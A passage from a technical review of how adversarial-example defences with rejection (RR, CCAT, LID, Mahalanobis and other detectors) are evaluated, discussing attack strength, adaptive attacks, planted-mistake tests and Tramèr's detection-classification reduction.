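However, these results come from PGD-100, which CCAT resists far better than it resists the multi-target attack. Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with attacks that also raise confidence, at limits of 0.03 and 0.06 (about 8/255 and 15/255), and took the worst case for each image. On CIFAR-10, raising the limit increased CCAT's error on accepted images from 68.4% to 92.4% and that of a network trained only on attacked images from 59.9% to 90.3%, so CCAT had no advantage at either limit. CCAT kept a large advantage on SVHN, where its error rose from 39.1% to 53.1%, compared with a rise from 56.0% to 88.4% for the network trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. CCAT's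 robustness to larger changes therefore depends on both the attack and the images.

A tester who raises the perturbation limit may also need to change the step size. *RAID* (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images with ten steps of PGD and measured how much the attack reduced the detectors' AUC. At a limit of 8/255, the best step size tested was 0.01, which reduced the AUC by 64.8%, while a step size of 0.05 reduced it by only 40.1%. At 16/255, the best was 0.03. A ten-step attack that keeps its old step size at a new limit may therefore look weaker than it could be. Step size matters less for PGD-100, because 100 steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the full range from −16/255 to 16/255 six times.

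### Why AutoAttack gave 84.32%

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD as starting with large steps and returning to the best image found so far whenever it halves the step size. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss that doesn't change when all the network's raw scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square, which uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

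AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD against plain classifiers, and RR's base accuracy was lower under AutoAttack (48.62%) than under PGD-10 (54.40%). But RR's TPR-95 accuracy was 84.32% under AutoAttack, 26 points higher than under PGD-100. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack reduced base accuracy to 25.20%, but TPR-95 accuracy was 70.99%.

The scores differ because AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged when it can't fool the classifier. PGD returns an attacked image either way, and even a failed attack usually lowers the probability of the true class. So under PGD, the rejector has to distinguish attacked images the classifier gets right from attacked images it gets wrong. Under AutoAttack, every correctly classified image is clean and most of the misclassified ones are attacked, so the rejector mostly has to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, which is much easier.

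Mistakes are easier for RR to reject under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. The ratio $f/t$, the fraction of mistakes accepted divided by the fraction of correct predictions accepted, is 0.85 under PGD-10 and 0.18 under AutoAttack. If RR accepts 95% of correct predictions in both cases, it accepts about 81% of mistakes under PGD-10 and 17% under AutoAttack.

The 84.32% figure is meaningful for an attacker who first checks each image against the classifier and submits a changed version only if it fools the classifier. It isn't directly comparable with PGD-100 results, because more than the strength of the attack has changed. For a fair comparison, a tester would have to save the attacked image from each failed attempt and give it to the rejector.

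### More fooled images can mean a higher score

A stronger attack on the classifier can raise TPR-95 accuracy even if it returns an attacked image every time. Consider an invented test with 100 images and a threshold fixed beforehand on clean images:

| Attack | Labels right | Labels wrong | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack on the classifier | 60 | 40 | 57 | 32 | 57/89 = 64.0% |
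| Stronger attack on the classifier | 50 | 50 | 48 | 15 | 48/63 = 76.2% |
| Attack on classifier and rejector | 50 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 48/93 = 51.6% |

The stronger attack on the classifier causes 50 mistakes, but the rejector catches 35 of them, compared with only 8 of the 40 caused by the weak attack. This can easily happen with R-Con, because it estimates the same probability that a cross-entropy attack lowers. An attack that keeps increasing the loss after the predicted label has changed may therefore make the mistake easier to reject. The last attack causes no more mistakes than the one above it, but it finds versions of the inputs that the rejector accepts.

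What, then, does a score under attack say about the worst case? Let $a$ stand for one choice of an allowed version of every test image. With the threshold fixed, let $C(a)$ and $W(a)$ be the numbers of right and wrong labels that the rejector accepts. The worst-case accuracy is

$$\min_a \frac{C(a)}{C(a) + W(a)} .$$

Any attack produces one such choice, so its score is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Only an exhaustive search or a proof could show how far apart the two are. As Gowal and colleagues point out for plain classifiers, an attack that misses the worst images can give a false sense of security.

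For a plain classifier, an attack that fools more images always gives a tighter upper bound, because accuracy is the share of images that remain correct. With a rejector, a stronger attack on the classifier can give a looser bound than a weak one, as it does in the table. All three percentages there are valid upper bounds, and the tightest so far is 51.6%. A tester who reported only the attack with the lowest base accuracy could have reported 76.2%.

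Choosing the worst version of each image from existing attacks can give a tighter bound than any single attack, without running a new one. A wrong label that the rejector accepts lowers accuracy most. A refusal is the next worst, since it removes a right answer from the count, and an accepted right label is best for the system. Suppose a tester combines the weak attack and the stronger attack on the classifier in this way. The weak attack already gives 32 accepted mistakes. If the stronger one adds 5 on other images, and the system accepts a right label under both attacks on 46 images, the combined accuracy is 46/83, or 55.4%, well below the 64.0% and 76.2% under the separate attacks.

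### Eight detectors under five attacks

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, published a comparison that shows the same effect on a much larger scale. They attacked CLIP, a model that labels images by matching them with text, on photographs from ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 3/255. Eight detectors then scored the attacked images. Each detector had one threshold, set on 50,000 normal images to give a false alarm on about 0.1% of them. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that each detector flagged, so attacks that failed to fool CLIP don't count:

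| Detector | PGD-40 | PGD-100 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 99.97 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.48 | 100.00 |
| TTP | 95.56 | 98.76 | 99.77 | 59.08 | 99.64 |
| CSR | 76.55 | 93.64 | 98.79 | 18.55 | 98.99 |
| GeoLID | 22.31 | 26.94 | 27.07 | 12.59 | 26.65 |
| Feature Squeezing | 21.46 | 29.26 | 35.75 | 34.77 | 36.56 |
| ResidualDiag | 19.37 | 27.14 | 40.44 | 4.78 | 40.90 |
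| ResidualMSE | 18.30 | 25.44 | 38.52 | 4.68 | 39.27 |
| Defend-CLIP | 13.80 | 10.80 | 0.10 | 53.91 | 0.26 |

Six of the eight detectors detect the attack more easily at 100 steps than at 40. The score for CSR, which measures how an image's features change after frequency filtering, rises from 76.55% to 93.64%. A paper that reported only PGD-100 would make CSR look like a strong detector on a test that appears more demanding because it uses more steps.

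Changing the loss to DLR has the opposite effect, lowering most of the scores. CSR drops to 18.55%, and TTP, which checks how the model responds when the image gets extra padding, drops from 95.56% under PGD-40 to 59.08%. Defend-CLIP, which measures how far an image's features drift under different levels of noise, rises from last place under PGD-40, with 13.80%, to third under DLR, with 53.91%.

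PGD-40 and the DLR attack fool CLIP almost equally often, so the change in scores does not come from a higher success rate. PGD-40 succeeded on 3,066 images. Under the DLR attack, TTP missed 1,251 images, or 40.92% of the successful attacks, which implies about 3,057 successes. The two attacks would look nearly the same in a test without a detector.

AutoAttack includes a DLR attack, yet the detectors' results under AutoAttack nearly match those under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The cross-entropy attack comes first and fools CLIP on almost every image, so the DLR attack runs on very few. A combination of attacks built to measure base accuracy can therefore be a weaker test of a detector than one of its component attacks. A tester can avoid this by running every attack on every image and keeping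 the version that the detector is least likely to flag.

VoteAlign, Wan and Yang's detector, flags at least 99.48% of successful attacks in every column. It was trained on PGD attacks, so its result under DLR is good evidence that it can detect attacks that use a loss it wasn't trained on. But all five attacks are designed only to fool CLIP, not to lower VoteAlign's score.

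## Attacks that target the rejector as well as the classifier

All five attacks on CLIP were oblivious, meaning they did not account for the detectors. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the rejector accepts. Researchers usually assume that this attacker has a copy of both and knows the rule for refusing.

A real attacker who wants a system to act on a wrong label gains nothing if the system rejects the input, and so has good reason to account for the rejector.

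The multi-target attack and GAMA both lower RR's TPR-95 accuracy further than PGD-100 does, but they are still oblivious attacks because neither uses R-Con at any step.

### Lowering one probability or raising another

PGD-100 maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the classifier gives the true class. Two adversarial examples can therefore have the same loss even if the classifier is confident in one wrong class for the first and spreads its probability over several classes for the second. A confidence-based rejector would accept the first and reject the second.

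To attack CCAT, Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the highest probability among the wrong classes,

$$\max_{k \ne y} f(x')[k] .$$

If the classifier assigns a wrong class a probability of at least 0.9, the true class has at most 0.1, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 2.30. High confidence in a wrong class therefore guarantees a high loss, but the loss can also be high when confidence is low.

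*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent for a classifier with a rejector. An attack can fail even if it finds the maximum of an inconsistent loss, so extra steps and restarts won't necessarily help.

With R-Con the mismatch is worse, because R-Con estimates the very probability that PGD-100 lowers. Here are three points from an invented attack on a picture of a dog, with a perfect correction, so that R-Con equals true confidence:

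| Point in the run | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Loss | R-Con | With a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.70 | right, accepted |
| Middle | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.42 | wrong, accepted |
| End | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.05 | wrong, refused |

PGD-100 returns the last point of the attack, so the test counts a misclassified input that the rejector caught. An earlier point in the same attack was also misclassified, and the system would have accepted it.

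With a perfect R-Con, a threshold of 1/2 would reject every misclassified input, even under an adaptive attack. But the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions can be lower than 1/2. It must have been lower in Pang and colleagues' preliminary experiment, because true confidence fell short of 100% TPR-95 accuracy on the adversarially trained network. Even with a perfect R-Con, an attacker could then get misclassified inputs accepted by keeping the true class's probability between the threshold and 1/2. In practice R-Con also has errors, which give the attacker more ways to succeed.

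### Pang and colleagues' adaptive tests

Pang and colleagues ran two adaptive tests of RR. One measures how robust the system is when the attacker's changes stay within a fixed limit, and the other measures how large a change the attacker needs to succeed.

The fixed-limit test runs PGD with 500 steps and 10 restarts for each of five objectives, which takes 25,000 gradients per image, 25 times as many as the main test's attack. The additional steps probably matter little by themselves, since RR lost only 0.64 points between 100 and 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD. The change of objective makes this test harder. Pang and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole, including the adaptive ones, that RR improves robustness when combined with different kinds of adversarial training.

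Trying several objectives is sensible because nobody knows beforehand which will work best against a given rejector. The lowest of the five results is the most informative because it is the tightest upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

The other test searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the attack succeed. For RR on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ measure, Pang and colleagues report a minimal distortion of 14.99 for fooling the classifier alone and 38.58 for fooling both the classifier and the rejector. The unit is almost certainly one pixel level, or 1/255, and the figures are presumably averages over images. An average of about 15 levels is plausible because PGD-10 with a limit of 16 levels left RR's base accuracy at about a third.

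On these figures, an attacker who also has to get past the rejector needs changes about 2.6 times as large. The test's definition of success inflates this ratio. An attack counted as successful only if the rejector's score was above the median score on the training data, a requirement that about half of the training inputs would fail. A TPR-95 threshold is much more lenient, because it rejects only the lowest-scoring 5% of correct predictions.

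Suppose the median is 0.75 and the TPR-95 threshold is 0.40. At a distortion of 12 levels, the attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" with an R-Con of 0.45. The system would accept this mistake at the TPR-95 threshold, but the test doesn't count it because 0.45 is below the median. If the attack needs 30 levels to push R-Con above 0.75, the test records 30 for this image instead of 12.

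So 38.58 overstates the distortion needed against a system with a TPR-95 threshold. If the searches found the smallest possible changes, the correct figure would be between 14.99 and 38.58, since the attacker still has to fool the classifier but has an easier rejector to get past. But a search can miss a smaller change that would have worked, which makes both figures too high.

An average also can't show how many images are vulnerable within a given limit. If half of the images needed 5 levels and the other half needed about 72, the average would be 38.58, but an attacker limited to 8 levels could still succeed on half of them. The fixed-limit test is more relevant to a claim about the 8/255 threat model.

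### What the separability theorem assumes

Pang and colleagues' theorem about separating right answers from wrong ones with confidence and R-Con together holds whatever attack produced the input. It has two premises, which share an error level $\xi$ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

- **Confidence:** the classifier's confidence at $x$ is above $1/(2-\xi)$.
- **Correction:** at $x$, the correction $A(x)$ differs by at most $\xi/2$ from the ideal correction, which is true confidence divided by confidence.

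If both premises hold, R-Con is above 1/2 when the classifier is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong.

The proof takes two short steps. Let $c$ be the classifier's confidence. If its answer is right, the ideal correction is 1, so $A(x)$ is at least $1 - \xi/2$, which equals $(2-\xi)/2$. The confidence premise puts $c$ above $1/(2-\xi)$. These two lower bounds multiply to exactly 1/2, so R-Con, which is $c$ times $A(x)$, must be above 1/2.

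If the answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most $1-c$. The ideal correction is then at most $(1-c)/c$, which gives

$$\text{R-Con}(x) \le c\left(\frac{1-c}{c} + \frac{\xi}{2}\right) = 1 - c\left(1 - \frac{\xi}{2}\right) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

With a perfect correction, $\xi$ can be 0, and the theorem covers every input with confidence above 1/2. If the correction can be off by 0.25, $\xi$ has to be at least 0.5, and the theorem covers only inputs with confidence above 2/3.

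The two premises can be combined into one condition. For an input with confidence $c$, some suitable $\xi$ exists whenever the correction's error is less than $1 - 1/(2c)$:

| Confidence | Correction error must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |

The theorem allows larger errors at high confidence because the ideal R-Con values for right and wrong answers are then further apart. At a confidence of 0.9, the ideal R-Con is 0.9 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.55, it is 0.55 for a right answer and at most 0.45 for a wrong one.

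The theorem doesn't prevent an attacker from breaking the correction premise. The correction is the output of a trained network, and the premise requires it to be accurate at the exact input the attacker chooses. A small average error on test images doesn't establish this accuracy, because the attacker can search the allowed region for an input where the error is large.

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1 for a picture of a dog. The ideal correction is 0.125, so R-Con should be 0.1. If the attacker alters the image so that the probabilities stay the same but the correction is 0.7, R-Con rises to 0.56 and the wrong prediction looks correct. The correction's error is then 0.575, above the theorem's limit of 0.375 at this confidence.

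Pang and colleagues' minimal-distortion test suggests that this happens, at least with large changes. If the training median was above 1/2, as seems likely for clean images, every success in that test was a wrong answer with an R-Con above 1/2. R-Con can't exceed confidence, so confidence was also above 1/2, and the theorem implies that the correction's error was too large. These successes required changes of about 39 levels on average, so they don't show how often an attacker could do the same within 8 levels.

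A tester has the true labels, so they could test the premise directly by reporting how often the correction's error stays within the theorem's bound under an adaptive attack.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the scores in the main results table, because those come from rejecting on R-Con alone, at a threshold the tester sets. A coupled rule based on the theorem would reject an input if its confidence was at most $1/(2-\xi)$ or its R-Con was at most 1/2. In the middle of the invented attack, the classifier makes a mistake with 0.48 for "cat" and 0.42 for "dog". The coupled rule rejects it on both grounds, while R-Con alone with a threshold of 0.4 accepts it. The coupled rule would also reject every correct prediction with a confidence of 1/2 or less. An adversarially trained network may make many such predictions, so the rule might reject far more than 5% of correct predictions.

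### Retesting LID and Mahalanobis detectors

Stutz and colleagues retested LID and the Mahalanobis detector, another well-known detector that looks for unusual features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class, allowing for how widely that class normally spreads in each direction. They ran both detectors on a published ResNet-34, with a threshold that kept 99% of correctly classified clean images.

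The table gives the error rate on accepted images, in percent. The first row is a ResNet-20 with ordinary training that rejects on confidence:

| Rejector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.03 | SVHN, clean | SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7.4 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 99.9 |
| LID | 4.9 | 99.0 | 2.2 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.9 | 94.1 | 2.2 | 73.0 |

On attacked CIFAR-10 images, 99% of the answers that LID accepted were wrong. The Mahalanobis detector did little better on CIFAR-10 but was still somewhat useful on SVHN.

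These attacks weren't even fully adaptive. Stutz and colleagues used two versions of PGD, one that lowered the true class's probability and one that raised a wrong class's, and neither used the detector's score to choose its steps. They ran up to 1,000 steps and up to 25 restarts, and only afterwards used the score, to keep the version of each image that the detector scored worst on. The detectors also had an advantage over CCAT and adversarial training, because each had a final component trained separately for every threat model. An attack that used the detection score at each step could only have made the detectors' results worse, though on CIFAR-10 they were already almost as bad as they could be.

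The same detectors rejected nearly all the CIFAR-10 images produced by an attack that started from random noise and raised the classifier's confidence. LID accepted 0.1% of them and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 2.4%. The detectors can recognise images that look nothing like the training data, but a slightly altered photograph still has many ordinary features.

We can't predict from the 99.0% error how LID would do in Pang and colleagues' comparison. That comparison uses LID with adversarially trained classifiers, so even a useless rejector would have an error of only about 50%.

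*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports that a detector with an AUC of 0.994 under a weak attack failed almost completely under one aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that almost no defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The paper tests thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, using new attacks designed for each. The attacks got past all thirteen and reduced their accuracy substantially below what the original papers had reported. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other didn't reply.

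Two of the thirteen closely resemble the rejectors discussed here. One detects attacked inputs by comparing the classifier's scores with and without random noise added to the image. The new attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and then to 0% once they also accounted for the randomness. The other chooses a label using a model of how images in each class arise, then rejects inputs with unusual scores. Its original evaluation included attacks on all of its components at once, which failed even with large changes to the image. A simpler attack reduced its accuracy to 1% with changes limited to 8/255.

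Almost all of the thirteen original evaluations had included some kind of adaptive attack. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The new attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single strategy worked against every defence.

This is a good reason to be cautious about Pang and colleagues' adaptive tests too. Five objectives are better than one, but all five could be poorly suited to the defence. The failure of the thirteen defences doesn't show that RR would also fail, because they weren't chosen at random. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and the paper doesn't claim that those ideas are worthless. RR also starts from an adversarially trained classifier, which would keep much of its accuracy even if an attacker made the rejector useless.

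### A detector trained on adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, describes a detector trained on adaptive attacks. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier learns to correctly label images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class is below a threshold. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

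The main test attacked each detector through its own score, using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. An attack had to make the classifier return one particular wrong label, and only successful attacks counted. These are the averages over three training runs on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives (%) | Attacks accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
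| Activation-based | 0.030 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | 0.006 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.6 | 99.3 |
| Confidence | 0.027 | 0.5 | 99.4 |

The last two columns don't add up to 100 because the first of them uses one threshold for all classes, while the second uses the system's separate thresholds.

An AUC of 0.006 means the detector scored the attacked image as more trustworthy than the clean one in 99.4% of pairs. Reversing the detector wouldn't help, because an adaptive attacker would then push the score the other way. It would have helped with GDA, which had an AUC of 0.461 under an oblivious attack.

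The verifier does far better than the other four detectors, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks. The 38.8% is a detection rate, so it can't be compared with a TPR-95 accuracy. The classifier had no adversarial training, and across the experiments the attacks succeeded on at least 96.4% of images. On attacked images, the system therefore accepts many wrong answers and almost no right ones. If it accepts 57.2% of successful attacks, its accuracy on accepted images can be at most about 6%.

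Most of the verifier's advantage comes from training on adaptive attacks. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving these attacks out of training reduced its AUC from 0.817 to 0.010 and raised the share of attacks it accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures in the paper's full title, patterns of internal activity typical of each class, didn't help detection. They shaped some of the training attacks, but a verifier trained without the signatures had a higher AUC (0.832 compared with 0.791), though it was less accurate on clean images.

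Two other $\ell_\infty$ attacks that the verifier hadn't seen in training gave nearly the same results as PGD. One was Auto-PGD, and the other took images from AutoAttack and then refined them against the detector. The protection carried over less well to an attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.0:

| Images | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255: attacks caught (%) | $\ell_2$ 3.0: attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
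| CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 | 46.9 | 62.0 |

The size of the limit may explain much of this pattern. On a 32-by-32 image, moving every value by 8 levels produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows much longer changes than any the verifier saw in training. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels. If the test used them at full size, the same 8-level change has a length of 5.2, which makes 3.0 the tighter limit. The low detection rates on CIFAR-10 and SVHN may therefore be due as much to longer changes as to the different way of measuring them. A tester could separate the two explanations by repeating the $\ell_2$ attack on the smaller images with a limit of 1.74.

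## How to tell whether an attack was strong enough

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered image through the system. If an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the limit or the attack missed one, and the score is the same either way. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a CIFAR-10 defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The defence's accuracy was 32.32% under the PGD attack from the original evaluation, but 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB, so the original figure was almost entirely due to a weak attack.

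### Enlarging the limit

No classifier can stay accurate if the limit is large enough. At a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, because no colour value is more than 128 levels away from 128. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for at most 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 10%, and an attack that leaves accuracy higher has missed changes that would make the classifier wrong.

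Pang and colleagues ran this check on RR with PGD-10, and base accuracy fell from 54.40% at 8/255 to 0.95% at 128/255. The drop rules out gradients too broken for PGD to follow, but it doesn't show that PGD-10 is strong at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced RR's base accuracy to 48.62% at that size, so PGD-10 had missed changes that cause misclassification for nearly 6% of the images.

These accuracies are measured before any refusals, so the check covers the classifier's gradients but not the rejector's. An adaptive attack also needs useful gradients from R-Con. A tester could check those by running the adaptive attack at increasing perturbation limits and counting the mistakes that the system accepts. With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with an ordinary photograph of a cat that the system accepts, so the count should approach 100% of the images.

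*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes a published detector whose results can't be right. Raghuram and colleagues reported that it missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits with an $\ell_2$ limit of 8.9, while flagging at most 20% of clean digits. That limit is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so for many images the attacker could submit a genuine digit of another class, which the detector has no grounds to reject.

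### Adding steps and restarts

A tester can also add steps and restarts until the scores stop changing. RR's scores barely change between 10 and 1,000 steps, so PGD-100 is unlikely to have stopped too early in optimizing its own loss. The range of step counts has to be wide, though, because CCAT's error on SVHN looked flat between 40 and 200 steps but had more than quadrupled by 1,000.

Even a real plateau shows only that more steps won't increase the particular loss PGD is maximizing. PGD may settle at a point where the true class, "dog", has a probability of 0.05 and several wrong classes share the rest, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 3.00. A point where "dog" has 0.2 and "cat" has 0.8 would be more likely to get past a confidence rejector, but its loss is only 1.61, so extra steps won't lead there.

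A convergence curve can also be flat because the attack made no progress. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD returns its starting point whether it runs for 10 steps or 1,000. Enlarging the perturbation limit would usually expose this fault, so the two checks work better together. For a rejector, the tester needs a separate convergence curve for each loss, including the adaptive ones.

### Planting a mistake for the attack to find

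Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a problem with a known solution. For each test image, they alter the network so that a harmful change certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed region, and one point at a corner of it, where every pixel value has moved by the full limit.
2. Run these points and the original image through every layer of the network except the last, and keep the resulting features.
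3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the corner point in one class, and the original image and the 999 other points in the other.
4. Run the defence's original attack on the altered network, and record whether it finds an input in the corner point's class.

If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak, because the corner point would have worked. The other layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hampers the attack on the real network also hampers it in this test. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try a few hundred random points on each image. If these succeed about as often as the attack, the planted problem is too easy to be much of a test.

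Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original attacks on eleven of the defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of these two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack found the planted mistake on only 4% of images. The code allowed the network's normalisation statistics to keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted mistake, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

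An evaluation must pass this test to be trustworthy, but passing isn't sufficient, since two faulty evaluations also passed. One attacked the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes changed a wrong prediction to the right one. The test can't detect this error because the altered network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted problem was too easy.

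### Planted mistakes for detectors

When the defense includes a detector, the planted point must also get past it, so Zimmermann and colleagues redraw the corner point until the detector accepts it. But the detector was tuned for the original network and may reject very few inputs in the altered problem, in which case an attack that ignores it would still pass. They therefore add an inverted test, which swaps the detector's decisions. The planted point is now one that the detector flags, and the attack must find a misclassified input that the detector also flags. An attack that ignores the detector may produce mostly accepted or mostly flagged inputs, but it is unlikely to pass both tests.

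The attack originally used to test Yang and colleagues' detector was not designed to evade it, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also makes the image's features resemble those of an input the detector accepts. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A tester could run the same tests on Pang and colleagues' five adaptive objectives. R-Con depends on the classifier's confidence, so the tester would have to compute it with the original last layer and use the new two-class layer only for the label. A high score on both tests would make the adaptive results much more convincing.

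### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr's main result lets readers check whether a claimed robustness is plausible without running a new attack. For this check, a system is robust on an image, at distance $\varepsilon$, if it labels the clean image correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. Refusing the clean image counts as a failure, so a system can't succeed by refusing everything. The robust error with detection, $\beta$, is the share of images on which the system fails.

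Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never refuses, with an error of at most $\beta$ under any attack within $\varepsilon/2$. Its error on clean images is no higher than the original system's, counting refusals as errors. The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The new classifier treats an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

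1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust on a picture of a dog at 8/255, and an attacker limited to 4/255 moves a red value from 120 to 124. The search can move it by another 4 levels, to anywhere from 120 to 128, which is within 8 levels of the original. The same is true of every other value, so any label the search finds must be "dog". The search always finds a label, because the clean image lies within 4/255 of the attacked one and the system accepts it.

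With a real network, this search would be too slow to be practical. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be a breakthrough, because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but does far worse on new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has shown that unlimited computation couldn't make up for the lack of data, so an implausible result is suspect but not refuted.

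### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, Tramèr bounds a detector's robust error by adding its false positive rate, its miss rate on attacks, and the classifier's error on clean images. For Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, these are 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. An AUC alone isn't enough for this calculation, because it doesn't give the detector's two error rates at a single threshold.

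The table compares five detectors' claims with the best plain classifiers that Tramèr could find at half the distance:

| Detector | Images | Limit | Claimed robust accuracy with detection (%) | Best classifier at half the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| LID | MNIST | $\ell_2$ 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
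| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 2.9 | at least 75 | 30 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr examined, twelve had results that implied a better classifier than anyone had built. Most of the evaluations of those twelve had used only fixed attacks. The results for the detector by Roth and colleagues look plausible by this standard, but later attacks broke it, so plausible results can still be wrong.

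RR's results also look plausible. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports that under a set of adaptive attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, RR with a ResNet-20 had a robust error with detection of 51.2% at 8/255 and 88.7% at 16/255. By the theorem, the result at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 48.8% accuracy at 4/255, far below the best classifier's 79%. Plain confidence had an error of 50.0% at 8/255 in the same test, so RR lost the small lead it had under PGD-100. A gap of 1.2 points on 1,000 images is too small to show which is better.

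Tramèr also proves the converse: a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector refuses any input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Allowing a defence to refuse inputs seems to about double the limit at which it can guarantee a given accuracy.

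### Pang and colleagues' reply

Pang and colleagues respond to Tramèr by estimating how hard it is to learn their correction $A(x)$. Their separability theorem requires $A(x)$ to be within $\xi/2$ of the ideal correction. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\xi/2$, a network that picks the bin containing the ideal correction is close enough. Learning the correction therefore becomes a classification task with $2/\xi$ classes, rounded up.

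They also allow the error to be measured as a ratio, with bin edges that grow by a constant factor. Their Theorem 2 takes whichever method needs fewer classes:

$$N = \left\lceil \min\left( \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{\log\frac{2}{2-\xi}} + 1,\; \frac{2}{\xi} \right) \right\rceil,$$

where the lowest bin in the ratio method runs from 0 to $\rho$. For $\xi = 0.1$, equal bins give 20 classes, while the ratio method with $\rho = 0.01$ would need 91.

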